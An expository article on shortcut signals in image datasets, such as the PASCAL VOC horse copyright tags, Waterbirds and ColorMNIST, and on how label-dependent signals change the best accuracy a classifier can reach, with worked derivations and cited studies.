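# Shortcut signals in image datasets and the best accuracy a classifier can reach

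## What a shortcut signal is

A shortcut signal is a property of the images in a dataset that predicts their labels without being part of what the labels mean. The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to compare object-recognition programs. Its 2007 edition has 9,963 photographs and covers twenty kinds of object, including horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag, a small copyright mark near the bottom edge. The organisers had gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

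Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, came across the tags while working out which pixels influenced a classifier's output. They were studying a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. On tagged horse pictures, the most influential pixels were in the corner with the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of such a picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. They called this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements.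 It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

The problem didn't show up in the test scores, because the tags were in the test photographs too. Lapuschkin and colleagues report average precision, a measure of how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% on horses, and a neural network that ignored the tag scored 81.60%. Over all twenty classes the network was far ahead, 72.12% to 59.99%. The tag may not be what narrowed the gap on horses, because the two classifiers also scored about the same on chairs and sofas, where the study reports no tag, and the Fisher vector classifier also used the hurdles in show-jumping pictures.

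### The best accuracy a dataset allows

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An image's label in a dataset is the class that a person or an automatic procedure recorded for it, which can be wrong. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of every pairing of image $x$ and label $y$ that the process behind the dataset can produce. It covers how common horses are, what horse pictures look like, and how often a tag comes with them. It also determines the posterior $p(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of each label given the image.

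The best possible classifier picks the label with the highest posterior for every image. Its accuracy is

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y \, p(y \mid x)\right],$$

the accuracy ceiling of that distribution. Statisticians usually quote the complement, $1 - A^*$, as the Bayes error.

The best accuracy a classifier can reach can be well below 100%. For example, suppose 1,000 photographs, 500 of class A and 500 of class B, are so blurred that each shows only a round or a long silhouette. Of the 500 round silhouettes, 450 are A and 50 are B. Of the 500 long ones, 450 are B and 50 are A. The best rule labels round silhouettes A and long ones B, which gets 900 right, so the highest possible accuracy is 90%. A bigger network would not help, because pictures with different labels look identical.

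If we add a white patch to one corner of every A picture and to a different corner of every B picture, the best achievable accuracy rises to 100%. The silhouettes are no more informative than before, but the patch changes the joint distribution of images and labels, and therefore the posterior. A patch that matches the label less reliably raises the best achievable accuracy by less, or not at all, depending on the posterior given both silhouette and patch. The best achievable accuracy is therefore defined only for a specific distribution.

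The usual ways of training and testing a classifier do not penalise it for using such a patch. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The loss for an image is large if the classifier gives its recorded label a low probability. A same-distribution test then measures accuracy on held-out images from the same process. These images carry the same signal equally often, so a rule based on the patch does well in both training and testing.

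### Core content and signal

Core content, $C$, is the part of the image that the label is about, such as the horse itself. A shortcut signal, $S$, predicts the recorded label in the dataset but is not part of what the label means. Predicting the label is a weak requirement. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, counts an attribute as a data artifact if knowing it changes the probability of at least one label, that is, if $p(y \mid a) \neq p(y)$ for some value $a$. The horse tags easily meet this requirement. A tag is strong evidence for a horse, but a missing tag is little evidence against one, because four in five horse pictures have no tag.

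Shortcut signals take many forms. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 correlations that mislead large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its categories include objects that often appear together (the models took a person walking with ski poles to be skiing) and background context (they took a person near a lake to be wet). Other signals are hard to see. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) broke images down into spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse ripples that add up to a picture. For some classes of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, a trained network could recognise the class from about 5% of the frequencies. Many of these patterns correspond to texture, and it is debatable whether texture is part of the core content of a class such as "leopard".

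### A correlation in the data and a model's reliance on it

A signal can predict the label in a dataset even if a particular classifier doesn't use it. *UNMASK* formally distinguishes the attributes correlated with the label from those a trained model relies on, which may be only some of them, and treats finding each set as a separate task.

The horse photographs already suggest this, since the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag and the neural network ignored it. But the comparison is imperfect because their training data differed. The Fisher vector classifier trained on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. The network trained first on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute much of the difference in behavior to the ImageNet training.

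*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) compares several networks that learned general-purpose image representations without class labels. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each network to tell apart eight kinds of truck from ImageNet. Some garbage-truck pictures have a logo in the lower left corner. CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, treated two such pictures as similar partly because of the logo. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which train by matching altered copies of the same image, responded to the truck. When the researchers inserted the logo into every picture, so that it no longer helped tell the trucks apart, the accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They attribute CLIP's reliance on the logo to its training, which amplifies text in images because text helps match them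 with captions. The pictures and labels were the same for every network, so the difference in reliance came from the networks. Even if one classifier ignores a shortcut signal, another trained on the same dataset may therefore rely on it.

### Where the correlations come from

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, sort these correlations by whether they come from the world or from the way a dataset samples it. A world-induced correlation exists before anyone takes a photograph. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. A sampling-induced correlation appears only in the dataset, because the sample distorts the real distribution. In their example, the photographer signed the pictures of waterbirds but not those of landbirds.

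Data collection is the most familiar source of the second sort, which includes the horse tags, scanner marks in medical images and compression traces in files. Processing can also introduce such signals. Lapuschkin and colleagues made photographs square by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the border is mostly sky, so the padding formed plain blue bands. They found that the neural network, the same one that had ignored the horse tags, used these bands to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

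People also create such correlations on purpose. An attacker can add a small coloured patch to some training images and give them all the same label, so that the trained classifier assigns that label to any image with the patch. Researchers also plant signals to study them. All these are label-dependent modifications, which are changes to an image where the label affects what the change looks like or how likely it is. The white patch on the blurred silhouettes is the simplest case.

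The origin of a shortcut signal affects whether it stays predictive after deployment. Water will remain some evidence for a waterbird in most places where people photograph birds, though it will be weaker evidence in some places than in others. If a copyright mark appears on the horse pictures in one dataset, there is no reason to expect it on horse pictures from another source.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

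Much of the research on shortcut signals uses one artificial dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted each onto a scene from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The researchers imitated a real correlation between birds and backgrounds but chose its strength themselves, putting 95% of the training set's waterbirds on water and 95% of its landbirds on land.

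An image is aligned if the signal points to its recorded label, as with a gull on the ocean, and conflicting if it doesn't, as with a gull in a bamboo forest. The alignment rate, $\rho$, is the fraction of images that are aligned, and is 0.95 in the Waterbirds training set. The two labels and two backgrounds form four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of them. The groups are very uneven in size, with only 56 of the 4,795 training images showing waterbirds on land.

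*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. Unlike in the training set, half the birds of each class in these sets are on water and half are on land, which leaves enough conflicting images to measure accuracy on them. To report an average, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. This estimates the accuracy on a test set with the same distribution as the training set.

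A classifier that read only the background would score 95% on this weighted average, 50% on the test images counted equally, and 0% in the worst group. With ordinary training, a standard network called ResNet50 reached an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Both figures are higher than the background alone could give, so the network was also using the bird, and reliance on a signal is evidently a matter of degree. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so its errors on conflicting images appear only when it is tested on new images.

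Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong, so a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would still score below 100% accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version of the dataset.

### When a signal counts as spurious

The correlation between such a signal and the label is usually called "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal and arises by chance or from a common cause. It can still be useful for prediction. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of high tides, which go with bright nights. The phase of the moon governs both, so one could forecast tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

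Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition of a spurious correlation. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers). Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that it does harm (80), and that a person would not use it (53). A paper could give more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what the developer or user intends.

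For example, the lake behind a bird is a shortcut signal when the task is to identify the kind of bird. When the task is to identify the habitat in the same picture, the lake is the core content and, as Steinmann and colleagues point out, the bird's features are spuriously correlated with the answer.

Once someone has settled what the label means, we can measure how well the tag or the lake predicts it by counting, so the matter is not left to taste. The appeal to new data needs the same care. Bell and Wang object that authors rarely say which new data they mean, and no correlation holds under every possible distribution. The claim that a signal "fails to generalise" is therefore complete only if the other distribution is named, and the same is true of claims about the accuracy ceiling.

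### Neighbouring terms

Shortcuts still have no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the distribution shifts, a feature with a non-causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. They define a core feature strictly, as one that takes the same value on two images if and only if their true labels agree, so it fully determines the label. The blurred silhouettes would not meet this definition, although they are what the label is about.

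Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious correlation as an association between the label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it and occurs in more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. This seems right, because if every class A image has a patch in one corner and every class B image has it in another, the patch's position always predicts the label but is still not part of the label's meaning. This case is also the hardest to catch, because the dataset has no images in which the patch and the label conflict.

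Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a relation in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task. In their usage, a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, and Clever Hans behaviour means using a shortcut. A "shortcut signal", by contrast, is the property in the images, whether or not any model uses it. "Confounder" is the most confusing of these terms. In causal analysis, it means a common cause. A bird's webbed feet and way of feeding help determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so these traits are the confounder, not the lake behind the bird. Many machine-learning papers nevertheless call the lake the confounder, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

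## Calculating the best achievable accuracy when the signal depends on the label

Adding a white patch in a different corner for each class raised the best achievable accuracy on the blurred silhouettes from 90% to 100%. Most shortcut signals match the label less reliably than that patch, and some alterations destroy part of the image. Calculating the best achievable accuracy in those cases requires finding the joint distribution after the alteration and then applying the formula for $A^*$ to it.

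### The distribution after the alteration

Let $\pi_y$ be the fraction of images in class $y$, and let $p(x \mid y)$ be the distribution of images in that class before the alteration. A rule $K_y(x' \mid x)$ gives the probability that an image $x$ of class $y$ turns into the image $x'$. If every class A image gets a patch in the top left corner, $K_A$ allows only one outcome for each image. A rule can also be random. In PASCAL VOC, the rule for horses would add a source tag with probability about one in five and otherwise leave the image unchanged.

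Different originals can turn into the same altered image, so the new joint distribution sums over all of them:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x', y) = \pi_y \int K_y(x' \mid x)\, p(x \mid y)\, dx.$$

Bayes' rule turns this into the new posterior,

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x') = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x', y)}{\sum_k p_{\text{new}}(x', k)}.$$

The new ceiling is then

$$A^*_{\text{new}} = \int \max_y \, p_{\text{new}}(x', y)\, dx'.$$

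### Alterations that ignore the label

Suppose every class gets the same rule, $K_y = K$. Someone might blur every photograph, compress every file in the same way, or toss a coin to choose the corner for each patch. None of this can raise the ceiling, because for any altered image $x'$

$$\max_y \int K(x' \mid x)\, p(x, y)\, dx \;\le\; \int K(x' \mid x)\, \max_y p(x, y)\, dx.$$

The right side is at least as large as the left because it lets the classifier choose the best label for each original separately, while the left requires one label for all the originals that could have produced $x'$. Summing both sides over all altered images gives the new ceiling on the left and the old one on the right, since the probabilities in $K$ add up to 1 for each original.

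Altering an image can't raise the best achievable accuracy if the altered image depends on the label only through the original image. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove this for two classes in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*. The result is a form of the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing an observation can't add to what it reveals about something else. Alterations often lower the best achievable accuracy. For example, taking the absolute value of a measurement can make two classes on opposite sides of zero indistinguishable (*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, 2020). *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that a reversible alteration leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged.

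The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, but a classifier trained on limited data can still gain from such processing. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes that form round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearer training average. If the clouds are far enough apart that the best possible accuracy is 90%, their formula gives this classifier an accuracy of about 74% with 1,000 dimensions and 100 training examples per class. If a projection cuts the data to 100 dimensions but preserves the distance between the classes, the best possible accuracy is still 90%, and the formula gives about 87%.

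The inequality does not apply to a label-dependent rule because there is no common $K$ to factor out of the choice of label. $K_A$ can give a high probability to an altered image that has probability zero under $K_B$. Because the rule uses the label, the altered image can reveal something about the label that the original did not.

### Alterations that erase content

If a classifier can reconstruct the original from the altered image alone, the best achievable accuracy cannot fall, because the classifier could then apply the best rule for original images. For the same reason, *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* counts adding any computed feature to an image as safe, as long as the image itself is kept.

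A real patch overwrites some pixels, so the original image can't be reconstructed perfectly. This doesn't affect the calculation if the lost pixels showed blank background. If they showed the beak that distinguishes two species, the patch removes evidence as well as adding it, and the best achievable accuracy can rise or fall. The calculation still works if the original posterior can be recovered, even when some of the original pixels can't.

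A label-dependent alteration can also destroy all the information in an image. Suppose an image is a single pixel $X$, which is 0 or 1 and always equals the label $Y$, and the two classes are equally common. The best achievable accuracy is 100%. If the alteration inverts the pixel only in class 1, the altered image is $X' = X \oplus Y$, where $\oplus$ (xor) gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. Every altered image is then 0, and the best achievable accuracy drops to 50%. Inverting the pixel again in class 1 would restore the original images, but the classifier doesn't know which images belong to class 1. An alteration that is reversible within each class can therefore still erase the content.

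*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) proposes deliberately altering images to increase the Bayes error, which lowers the best achievable accuracy, so that models trained on the data perform badly. This reduction applies only to the altered images. Clean photographs follow a different distribution, whose best achievable accuracy is unchanged, so if a model trained on altered images fails on clean ones, the cause must be what it learned.

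### Adding the evidence from content and signal

An image usually provides evidence about its label through both core content $C$ and a signal $S$. The simplest way to combine the two is with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one label's probability to the other's. Log-odds of 0 mean the labels are equally likely. A probability of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, and 99% to 4.6.

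Assume that $C$ and $S$ are independent given $Y$. In other words, among the images of one class, the position of the patch is no guide to the shape of the silhouette. Then $p(c, s \mid y) = p(c \mid y)\,p(s \mid y)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(1 \mid c,s)}{p(0 \mid c,s)} = \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \log\frac{p(c \mid 1)}{p(c \mid 0)} + \log\frac{p(s \mid 1)}{p(s \mid 0)}.$$

The first two terms on the right are the log-odds given the content alone. The first and third are the log-odds given the signal alone. Adding those two sums counts the prior, $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, twice, so one copy has to come off:

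$$\text{posterior log-odds} = \text{content log-odds} + \text{signal log-odds} - \text{prior log-odds}.$$

When the two classes are equally common, the prior log-odds are 0, but otherwise the correction can be large. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. The tissue in a scan, taken alone, raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%, and so does a mark from the scanner. Together they raise it to 90%.

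*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves this rule for two labels. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) derives the same decomposition for text classifiers. Under this rule, changing the signal shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every image. The shift doesn't change the predicted label when the image's content is clear, but it can decide the label when the content is ambiguous.

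Without conditional independence, the additive rule can undercount or overcount the evidence. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives an example of undercounting in which $C$ and $S$ are independent fair coins and $Y = C \oplus S$. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, so the additive rule stays at 50% accuracy, although the two together determine the label. The rule overcounts if, for example, someone places the patches according to the silhouettes, in one corner for round ones and the other for long ones. The patch then adds no information beyond the silhouette, so the ceiling stays at 90%, but adding it as a second independent cue would give 98.8% confidence.

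How well the assumption holds depends on how the data were produced. In Waterbirds, the researchers chose each background according to the bird's label, so the assumption is reasonable. The assumption is more doubtful for photographs taken outdoors. Gulls and mallards are both waterbirds, but gulls appear more often over the sea and mallards more often on ponds, so the background gives some information about the bird even within one class.

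### The patch example

The silhouettes in the earlier example were either round or long. Suppose now that a continuous measurement $C$ describes how elongated each one is. $C$ is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean $+m$ in class A and $-m$ in class B. If the classes are equally common, the best rule using content alone is to choose A when $C$ is positive. This rule is right with probability $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Setting $m = 1.2816$ makes the content-only ceiling 90%.

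Each image also has a white patch in one of two corners, which matches the label at rate $\rho$ independently of the silhouette. The content log-odds for class A are $2mC$, and the patch adds or subtracts $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The best rule therefore moves the cut-off on $C$ by

$$t = \frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

in favour of the class that the patch points to. An aligned image now has more room for error and a conflicting one has less. The accuracies are $\Phi(m+t)$ on aligned images and $\Phi(m-t)$ on conflicting ones, so the ceiling is

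$$A^*(\rho) = \rho\,\Phi(m+t) + (1-\rho)\,\Phi(m-t).$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, the patch adds $\log 19 = 2.94$ to the log-odds of the label it indicates, which moves the cut-off by 1.15. The best rule then classifies 99.2% of aligned images and 55.3% of conflicting images correctly. Since 95% of images are aligned and 5% are conflicting, the best achievable accuracy is $0.95 \times 99.2\% + 0.05 \times 55.3\% = 97.0\%$.

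The table gives the same calculation for other alignment rates. Each row uses the best rule for its rate. The last two columns show that same rule's accuracy after the patch becomes random ($\rho = 0.5$) and after the rate reverses to $1-\rho$.

| Alignment rate $\rho$ | Ceiling | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Same rule, random patch | Same rule, reversed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
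| 0.60 | 90.3% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| 0.80 | 92.7% | 96.6% | 77.1% | 86.8% | 81.0% |
| 0.90 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 66.4% | 82.4% | 69.6% |
| 0.95 | 97.0% | 99.2% | 55.3% | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 30.5% | 65.2% | 31.2% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |

These figures describe the best possible rule at each rate, assuming enough data and flawless training. A classifier must therefore have low accuracy on conflicting images to reach the highest possible overall accuracy. Above a rate of about 96.4%, the best rule misclassifies most of these images.

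At $\rho = 1$, the content adds no information about the label beyond what the patch gives. Silhouettes of every length occur in both classes, so every combination of silhouette and patch occurs in the data, always with the patch's label. A classifier can therefore reach 100% accuracy only by predicting the patch's label for every combination.

At a rate of 0.60, the patch raises the best achievable accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but lowers accuracy on conflicting images by 3.1 points, so relying on a weak patch is a poor choice if you expect conditions to change. Relying on a stronger patch can still help after a shift: the rule for $\rho = 0.95$ beats the content-only rule as long as the patch matches the label in at least 79% of the new images.

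### A tag on one class only

We can imitate the horse tags by replacing the patch with a tag that appears on 20% of class A images and no class B images. A tagged image is certainly A. An untagged image is slightly more likely to be B, with signal log-odds of $\log 0.8 = -0.22$, so the best cut-off for untagged images moves from 0 to 0.087. The best rule correctly classifies 90.7% of class A and 91.4% of class B, which gives an accuracy ceiling of 91.1%.

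This gain of about one point would be easy to overlook in a test score. If the tags disappear, the same rule scores 89.9%, almost as much as the best content-only rule. If a tag appears on every image, the rule always predicts A and scores 50%.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found a similar imbalance in trained networks. They added a small pattern to a few training images of one class in three standard datasets. Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they added the pattern to all the test images. Testing only on unmodified images can therefore fail to reveal a strong dependence on a rare signal.

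### When the content is a single yes/no cue

In the patch example, even a weak signal raises the best achievable accuracy, because some silhouettes lie so close to the cut-off that a little extra evidence can change the decision. This is not true of the original silhouettes, which were only round or long. Each one gives the right label with probability 0.9, so the content log-odds are always $+2.20$ or $-2.20$.

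If an added patch matches the label 80% of the time, independently of the silhouette within each class, it shifts the log-odds by 1.39, which is too little to outweigh the silhouette. The probability of the predicted label rises from 90% to 97.3% when the two agree and falls to 69.2% when they disagree. The patch never changes the predicted label, so the best achievable accuracy stays at 90%.

If the patch matches the label 95% of the time, the best classifier always follows the patch and reaches 95% accuracy. The silhouette then affects only the classifier's confidence. In general, when two yes/no cues are independent, the classes are balanced, and each cue has the same error rate in both classes, the best achievable accuracy equals the accuracy of the better cue. A signal raises the best achievable accuracy only if it is sometimes strong enough to reverse the decision based on content alone.

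Training can lead a classifier to use the signal even when the signal doesn't raise the best achievable accuracy. The loss in ordinary training is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the recorded label. With the 80% patch, the lowest achievable average loss falls from 0.325 to 0.252, so minimising the loss favours using the patch, although the best achievable accuracy stays at 90%.

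### ColorMNIST and errors in the labels

Sometimes the content of an image is clear but its recorded label is wrong. A classifier can beat the accuracy limit that such errors would otherwise set, without relying on luck, if it uses a shortcut signal that follows the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.

ColorMNIST, a dataset that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced, is a clean example. It uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its construction has three steps:

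1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the recorded label.
3. Choose red or green to match the recorded label, with an error rate of 20% in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set.

A classifier that reads every digit correctly matches the recorded label 75% of the time. The colour matches it 85% of the time, averaged over two training sets of equal size. Given the recorded label, colour and digit are almost independent, so the rule for two yes/no cues applies. The colour's log-odds of 1.73 exceed the digit's 1.10, so the best classifier follows the colour, and the highest achievable accuracy on the combined training distribution is 85%.

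This is possible because the colour was chosen after the flip, so it carries information about which labels are wrong. If the colour had been based on the preliminary label, it would have been a noisy copy of something the digit already shows, and the best achievable accuracy would have stayed at 75%. The same could happen if a person sorted photographs into folders by their recorded labels and a program then compressed each folder differently.

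A classifier can score higher on such labels while recognising the digits less accurately. The colour rule scores 85% on the recorded labels but identifies the digit's true group only 67.5% of the time. The digit rule scores 75% and identifies the true group every time.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, where the colours were mostly reversed. The training score is above 85% presumably because the network memorised some of the training images. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a network trained on labeled images from the reversed distribution reached 89.9%, close to the ceiling there. That ceiling is 90% because a colour that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90%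 of the time.

### The cost of removing the signal

Removing the patch at $\rho = 0.95$ lowers the ceiling from 97.0% to 90.0%. Those seven points were real accuracy on the original distribution, and no training method can recover them from the silhouettes alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes this loss as accuracy on the training distribution given up for robustness. It occurs whenever the core content doesn't completely determine the label and the signal adds information. If the content does determine the label completely, the ceiling is 100% with or without the signal, though a network may still use the signal because of how networks learn.

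Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a signal can reduce accuracy even when the signal adds no information. Their argument concerns models with more parameters than training examples. In such models, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

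The paper's smallest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, a target $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and a spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the minimum-norm solution is $\hat y = 2z_1$, which gives $z_2$ no weight because $z_2$ is zero in the training example. With $s$, the minimum-norm solution is $\hat y = z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha$ is near 2, the model with $s$ is almost exactly right, and removing $s$ makes it worse. Removing $s$ helps if $\alpha$ is negative or greater than 4.

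They also tested neural networks with 1,000 labeled training images. In one experiment, the task was to name the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits. The right digit matched the left in 90% of pairs. One network received the pair and, as a separate input, the right digit's label. The other received only the pair. Withholding the label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% when the digits matched and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when they differed.

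The second experiment used photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether the person wore lipstick, and the extra input stated whether the person wore earrings. Without that input, overall accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.5%, and the groups moved much further:

| Group | Share of images | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
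| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The average changed by one point, despite a gain of 26 points for people who wore only earrings and a loss of 11 for people who wore both.

Part of such a loss comes from having too little data and can be recovered. In the digit experiment, the gap between the two networks shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also had the network without the extra input learn to imitate the other network's answers on 50,000 unlabeled images, which brought its accuracy back to 92.7%. In the patch example at $\rho = 0.95$, neither method can recover the loss, because the silhouettes don't contain the missing information.

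### Why balanced data gives a stable classifier

At alignment rate $r$, a fixed classifier's accuracy is $r$ times its accuracy on aligned images plus $1-r$ times its accuracy on conflicting ones. The content-only rule, which ignores the patch, is 90% accurate on both kinds, so its accuracy is 90% at every alignment rate.

When the data is balanced, so that the signal is independent of the label, the best classifier follows this rule. At $\rho = 0.5$ the patch's log-odds are $\log 1 = 0$, so the posterior depends only on the content. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) prove a general version. The best classifier on the balanced distribution uses only the core content, has the same risk (expected loss) for every strength of the correlation, and has the lowest risk of all classifiers with that property. Constant risk alone does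 not make a classifier good, because one that always answers A also has a constant accuracy here, of 50%.

The proof requires that the label affect the image only through content that the signal leaves intact, and that this content can be recovered from the image. The class proportions must stay fixed, as must the way content and signal together produce an image. Only the frequency of each signal value within each class may change. The training data must also contain every combination of label and signal.

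If these conditions hold, it is possible to imitate balanced data by weighting. An image with label $y$ and signal value $s$ gets the weight

$$u(y,s) = \frac{p(y)\,p(s)}{p(y,s)}.$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, the weight is about 0.53 for an aligned image and 10 for a conflicting one. In a training set of 1,000 images, the 50 conflicting ones carry half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which 50 they are. Makar and colleagues add a penalty during training to reduce this variability. At $\rho = 1$ there are no conflicting images to weight, so the method cannot work.

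The condition that content stays separable from the signal is the easiest to violate. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two noisy measurements, $x_1 = y - z$ and $x_2 = y + z$, where $y$ is the target and $z$ is the signal. Adding them cancels $z$. But $x_2$ is less noisy, so the best predictor on balanced data gives it more weight, and some of $z$ remains in the prediction. The predictor's performance therefore changes when the relation between $y$ and $z$ changes, and can become worse than that of a guess that ignores the input. A colour tint over a whole photograph might mix with the object's own colour in this way, but a patch in an empty corner would not.

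*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) reaches a broader version of this conclusion. It advises against balancing by default because whether balancing works depends on the causal relations behind the data. Khani and Liang add that, with few training examples, knowing that signal and label are balanced is not enough to predict whether removing the signal will help or hurt. By contrast, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, take the success of balancing on common benchmarks as a sign that content and signal are often separable there.

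Even when all the conditions hold, the balanced rule is usually not the best one for a particular distribution. In the patch example, the ceiling is 97.0% at a rate of either 0.95 or 0.05, because at 0.05 a classifier can treat the patch as evidence for the opposite label. Sun and colleagues observed the same pattern on coloured digits and chest X-rays. As the correlation moved away from its training value, ordinary classifiers got steadily worse, while invariant ones stayed level. Classifiers that adapted to the new distribution did best when the correlation was strong in either direction.

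### Why the training distribution cannot identify the stable feature

All these calculations assume we know which feature is content and which is signal, but the joint distribution of images and labels doesn't determine this. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this using figures from ColorMNIST. Let $X_1$ be the digit's shape group and $X_2$ its colour, both binary. Over the combined training data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly this distribution.

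In the first process, the label comes from the shape, with a 25% error rate. The colour then follows the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second process, the label comes from the colour, with a 15% error rate, and the shape follows the label 80% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second. Shape is the stable feature in the first process and colour in the second. When the two halves are pooled, every combination of shape, colour and label has the same probability under both processes, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two processes.

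Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any such distribution, another process generates the same data but has different stable features. They define a stable feature as a direct cause of the label, which is narrower than being part of what the label means, but the problem is the same under either definition.

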